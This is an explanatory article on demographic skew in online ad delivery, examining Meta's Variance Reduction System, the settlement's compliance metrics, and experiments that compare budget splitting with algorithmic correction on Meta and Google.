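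An advertiser can approximate a random sample by reaching almost everyone in a small audience, which leaves the algorithm little choice over who sees the ad. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, did this on Facebook to study how comments under a post affect readers. They used equal budgets, a reach goal and one showing per person, as Burtch and colleagues recommend, and ran the ads for several weeks, until nearly all the users in each chosen area had seen them. The experiment reached about a million people, and the audiences for its different versions were balanced by gender and age. A similar campaign could estimate men's and women's baseline click rates, but the advertiser would also have to pay for the people who are most expensive to reach, and would still not see the platform's predictions.

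Even with a complete record, the skew might not divide neatly among its causes. Suppose a campaign could reach 100 men at 2 cents each and 100 women at 4 cents each, and that 60% of the men and 40% of the women are keen. It reaches all the men but only the 40 keen women, so its audience is 71% male, 21 points above an even split. If women cost the same as men, the skew would disappear, which suggests that price accounts for all 21 points. If women still cost 4 cents but were as keen as men, the male share would fall to 62.5%, which suggests that engagement accounts for about nine points. Both calculations are correct, but the two shares add up to more than the whole skew because the difference in keenness affects delivery only when the price is high enough to exclude lukewarm people.

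## Attempts to remove the skew and what they reveal about its causes

Outsiders cannot make a platform show an ad to a random sample of people. But an attempt to correct a skew changes how the platform delivers the ad, and the results can help narrow down the cause.

The simplest correction is to withhold gender from the software. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta offered housing, job and credit advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audiences. It found people whose online behaviour resembled that of an advertiser's customers, without considering their age, gender or ZIP code. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that still found demographic bias in these audiences. Such bias is expected if men and women differ in the remaining signals, as in the earlier example of people who had visited business websites. Meta has since withdrawn the tool.

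### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms discriminated in showing housing ads. The two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build a new delivery system. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) describes that system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta launched it for US housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads that October.

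The system compares an ad's impressions with the activity-weighted population described in the first section, which the settlement calls the eligible audience. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta calculates the measure explained in that section, which the settlement calls the variance. With only two groups, men and women, the variance is the gap between men's share of the ad's impressions and their share of the eligible audience's impressions. If men account for 45% of the eligible audience's impressions and 60% of the ad's, the variance is 15%. A limit of 10% would allow men's share of this ad's impressions to be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

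If the variance is too high, Meta adjusts the advertiser's bids. Each time the ad could be shown to someone, a machine-learning module receives the latest variance and the user embedding, Meta's mathematical summary of that person's behaviour, but not the person's gender or race. Based on patterns learned from past data, the module raises or lowers the bid for that person, whichever is likely to reduce the variance. In the worked example, the click campaign bid 5 cents for men and 4 cents for women. Cutting the bid for men by 10% and raising the bid for women by 12.5% would bring both to 4.5 cents. Meta then measures the variance again and repeats the process throughout the campaign.

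The module can change the gender mix only if the embedding carries some information about gender. The correction therefore relies on the same property of behavioural data that lets an auction produce a skew without a gender label.

To calculate the variance, Meta uses the gender that people report and leaves out anyone who doesn't report one. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

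Meta gives two reasons why delivery might be unfair. A model may predict some groups' interest wrongly, which engineers can try to fix. But people's real preferences may also reflect past injustice, which an accurate model would reproduce. Meta's Variance Reduction System corrects the outcome in either case. That makes it useful as a remedy, but one cannot tell from a balanced audience whether the system has offset a difference in engagement, a mistaken prediction or competition from other advertisers.

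### What the compliance figures measure

The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 10% or 5%. Meta had to meet them in stages. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share within 10% on gender had to reach 82.6% by April 2023 and 91.7% by the end of that year, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

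| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender variance within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender variance within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race variance within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race variance within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It also verified compliance in the two previous four-month periods. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. It did check whether small samples, privacy noise or missing impressions could have turned a failure into a pass, and concluded they had not.

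These figures do not show how much the VRS changed, because some ads would have met the limits without it. When Imana and colleagues ran ads with the system off, 15 of 18 (83%) had a gender variance below 5%, almost enough to meet the 84.5% target. The sample was small and the ads were not for housing, but the result suggests that the gender targets may not have been very demanding.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then. Meta had promised to post the reviewer's reports on Austin's page, but as of 18 July 2026 the page's latest update was from December 2023. The Justice Department's case page lists five reports, the last from late 2024. Outsiders could still test whether labelling an ad as housing changes who sees it, since Imana and colleagues did so using only an ordinary advertiser's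 tools.

### The same ads with and without the system

Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad and labelled one as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with website visits as its objective. The audiences, drawn from North Carolina voter lists, had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The two copies went to separate random groups so that they would not compete with each other. The researchers used half of the 36 pairs to measure skew by gender and half to measure skew by race.

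| Variance | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Above 10% in all 18 ads | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Gender | Below 5% in 15 of 18 ads | Further reduced in some cases |

The evidence that the system works is therefore much stronger for race than for gender, where there was little skew to remove.

The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which was 45% male and 42% Black. This is partly circular, because ads compared with their own average will tend to look balanced. But separate evidence supports the estimates. When the researchers uploaded their lists, Meta matched more women and white people to accounts, which left audiences that were about 45% male and 43% Black.

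Besides switching on the VRS, the housing label may also change what data the delivery model uses. Meta says that it has worked to remove protected characteristics, such as gender, from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada. In a further test, the audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without a label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label. If Meta removed the same data from all three categories, that removal cannot explain most of the change under the housing label. The result also suggests that the VRS does much less for job and credit ads, for which Meta does not have to meet the settlement's targets.

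With the balancing system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, which is the levelling down that Baumann and colleagues had predicted from their simulations.

### What the loss of reach suggests

Correcting a skew can raise or lower the number of impressions a budget buys, depending on the cause. Suppose two markets each have 1,000 auctions for men and 1,000 for women. In the first, men are more likely to click, so the campaign bids 6 cents for men and 3 cents for women, and the highest rival bid ranges from 0 to 10 cents for everyone. In the second, the campaign bids 6 cents for everyone, but the highest rival bid ranges from 0 to 10 cents for men and from 0 to 20 cents for women. Both campaigns start with an audience that is two-thirds male, then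 adjust their bids to reach men and women equally with the same total spending.

| Cause of the skew | Impressions before, men / women | Impressions after, men / women | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men click more | 600 / 300 | 474 / 474 | +5% |
| Women cost more | 600 / 300 | 424 / 424 | −6% |

In the first market, balancing the audience moves money from expensive auctions for men's impressions to cheaper ones for women's, so the campaign gets more impressions but fewer clicks. In the second, the advertiser has to buy more of the expensive impressions.

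The fall in reach under the VRS therefore looks more like an effect of skew caused by competition. This is weak evidence, though, because the system may be adjusting bids inefficiently. Reach can also fall because the same people see an ad more often, since it counts people rather than impressions.

Imana and colleagues tested whether the extra cost was avoidable by comparing the VRS with a budget split, which replaced one $20 campaign with four $5 campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split reached more people in each group than the VRS for the same total budget. At least part of the extra cost therefore came from Meta's method rather than from the aim of balancing the audience. The researchers did not propose the split as a finished solution, and they warn that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions.

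### Objections to the settlement's measure

The settlement counts impressions, but a person who sees an ad ten times has not received ten opportunities. Ebadolahi (2025) gives an extreme example in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an Upturn explainer based on Imana and colleagues' work. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, because its impressions are also evenly split. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring how many people in each group see the ad.

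The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest alone. Imana and colleagues examined more than 32,000 political ads that ran on Meta in 2024 and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet an 81% target, like the one for race, while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers do not show that Meta has done this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small campaigns.

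Ebadolahi adds that the system ignores other protected characteristics, such as disability, and combinations of race and gender. An ad could reach the right number of women and the right number of Black people but still reach few Black women.

Meta presents the system as progress in a field without settled standards. Austin, the company's vice president of civil rights, writes that Meta "cannot wait for consensus" before acting, and cites the reviewer's reports as confirmation that the company has met the agreed standards. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to Imana and colleagues' findings on cost.

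### Splitting the state agency's budget

The agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google tried a budget split for six weeks in January and February 2025. Corpus and Koenecke designed the split to include users of unknown gender. Google does not let advertisers target these users separately, but an advertiser can reach them together with one gender by excluding only the other.

For each goal, the researchers ran four campaigns in two pairs. The first pair had one campaign for women, and one for men and users of unknown gender. The second had one for men, and one for women and users of unknown gender. The pairs took turns, at varying times and on different days, so that the campaigns would not compete for the same people. The researchers split the budget equally between the campaigns for women and those for men.

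| Male share among labelled users | Original campaigns | One gender | One gender plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, maximising clicks | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Impressions, maximising clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Impressions, maximising conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

The single-gender campaigns split spending almost exactly in half between men and women, but men still received more impressions under both goals because women's impressions cost more. In the click campaigns, the shares of spending and impressions imply a price difference of about 10%.

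In the original campaigns, the male share was 6.4 points higher when the goal was clicks than when it was conversions. With spending split equally between men and women, the two goals differed by only 0.4 points, and the 99% confidence intervals (51.0–53.4% for clicks and 50.8–54.3% for conversions) rule out a gap as large as the original one. The engagement hypothesis predicts this result. If the goals produced different audiences because Google moved money toward the gender that responded better, the difference should disappear once Google can no longer do so.

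A gap of 5.3 points between the goals reappeared when unknown users were included. Google could then choose how much to spend on unknown users in each campaign. If unknown users clicked more readily than women, for example, the campaign for women and unknown users would have shifted money away from women, but the results don't show whether this happened.

### Higher prices or more men searching?

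In markets like those in the worked example, where everyone in a group clicks at the same rate, a difference in engagement cannot by itself explain why equal spending on single-gender campaigns reached more men. Suppose men and women make the same number of searches and attract the same rival bids. Equal budgets then pay for equal bids per impression, and so for equal numbers of impressions, even if men click more often.

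Higher rival bids for women are one possible cause of the skew. In the simplest market, where rival bids are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, that maximum would have to be about 20% higher for women to produce a 52.2% male audience. But about 20% more searches by men would have the same effect. A campaign with more searches to choose from can spend its budget on the cheaper ones, so men's impressions would cost less even if rivals bid the same for everyone. The split therefore shows that women's impressions cost the agency more, but not that other advertisers were bidding more for women. Because Google charges per click, a higher click-through rate (CTR) among the women reached could also have made their impressions cost more.

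Either explanation could help account for the 55% male audience in the original click campaign. The campaign's spending suggested that men's CTR was only about 5% higher than women's, which seemed too small a difference to produce that skew. In the simplest market, a 5% difference in CTR combined with a 20% difference in rival bids or searches gives a male share of about 56%. The skew may therefore have come mostly from prices or from who was searching, with engagement adding a little.

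The conversion campaign fits less well, because the same calculation requires women's conversion rate per impression to be about 30% higher than men's, and Corpus and Koenecke found only a marginal difference. Selection by the auction may have hidden part of a larger gap. The original campaigns may also have taken searches from each other, as described earlier, which would have made their audiences differ more.

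### Cost, and what six weeks can show

Including unknown users made the split cheaper, probably because the same budget could be spread over more searches. It also narrowed the difference in cost between men and women. Corpus and Koenecke recommend it as a middle ground, since the single-gender campaigns cost the most and the original campaigns the least. Imana and colleagues found that splitting a budget was cheaper than the VRS, which is consistent with this result because they did not compare splitting with ordinary delivery.

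The middle-ground version did little to balance delivery in the click campaign. The male share fell only from 55.0% to 54.7%, and the new figure's interval runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so there may have been no improvement. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that, at the original campaign's scale, this version would have reached about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 for the single-gender version. But in the conversion campaign, including unknown users brought delivery closest to an even split, while the single-gender version turned a slight lean toward women into a larger one toward men.

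These comparisons all set six weeks in winter against 31 weeks from April to November. The researchers did not run the original campaigns alongside the new ones, so changes in who was searching or what rivals were bidding could account for part of the difference. New campaigns also go through a learning period in which results are unstable, and this takes up a larger share of a six-week test. The single-gender campaigns both fixed the spending on each gender and removed unknown users, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated.

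A longer test could adjust the budgets as it ran, as Corpus and Koenecke recommend. If prices had stayed the same, giving women about 52% of the money would have evened out the click campaign. But extra spending would probably push the campaign into more expensive auctions, and in the simplest market women would then need about 54.5% of the budget. Varying the split and recording the price of each additional impression would reveal much more about competition than a single equal split.

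### Why platforms forbid these splits for homes, jobs and credit

The agency could divide its budget by gender because help for small businesses falls outside the categories that platforms restrict. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms do not let US advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by demographic group. For these ads, Meta prohibits targeting by gender, age or ZIP code, and requires any chosen location to cover a radius of at least 15 miles.

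The restrictions exist to stop advertisers from excluding people. Splitting the budget by gender requires one campaign that excludes men and another that excludes women, and each on its own looks the same as a discriminatory ad. An employer allowed to create both could put all its money into the one for men. Facebook rejected Lambrecht and Tucker's separate STEM ads for the same reason.

Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, without giving advertisers any control over gender or race. It already estimates race for the VRS and has tools that divide budgets automatically. To reach men and women equally, Meta would also have to allow for differences in price, since equal spending still left the agency's single-gender campaigns more than two points away from an even split.
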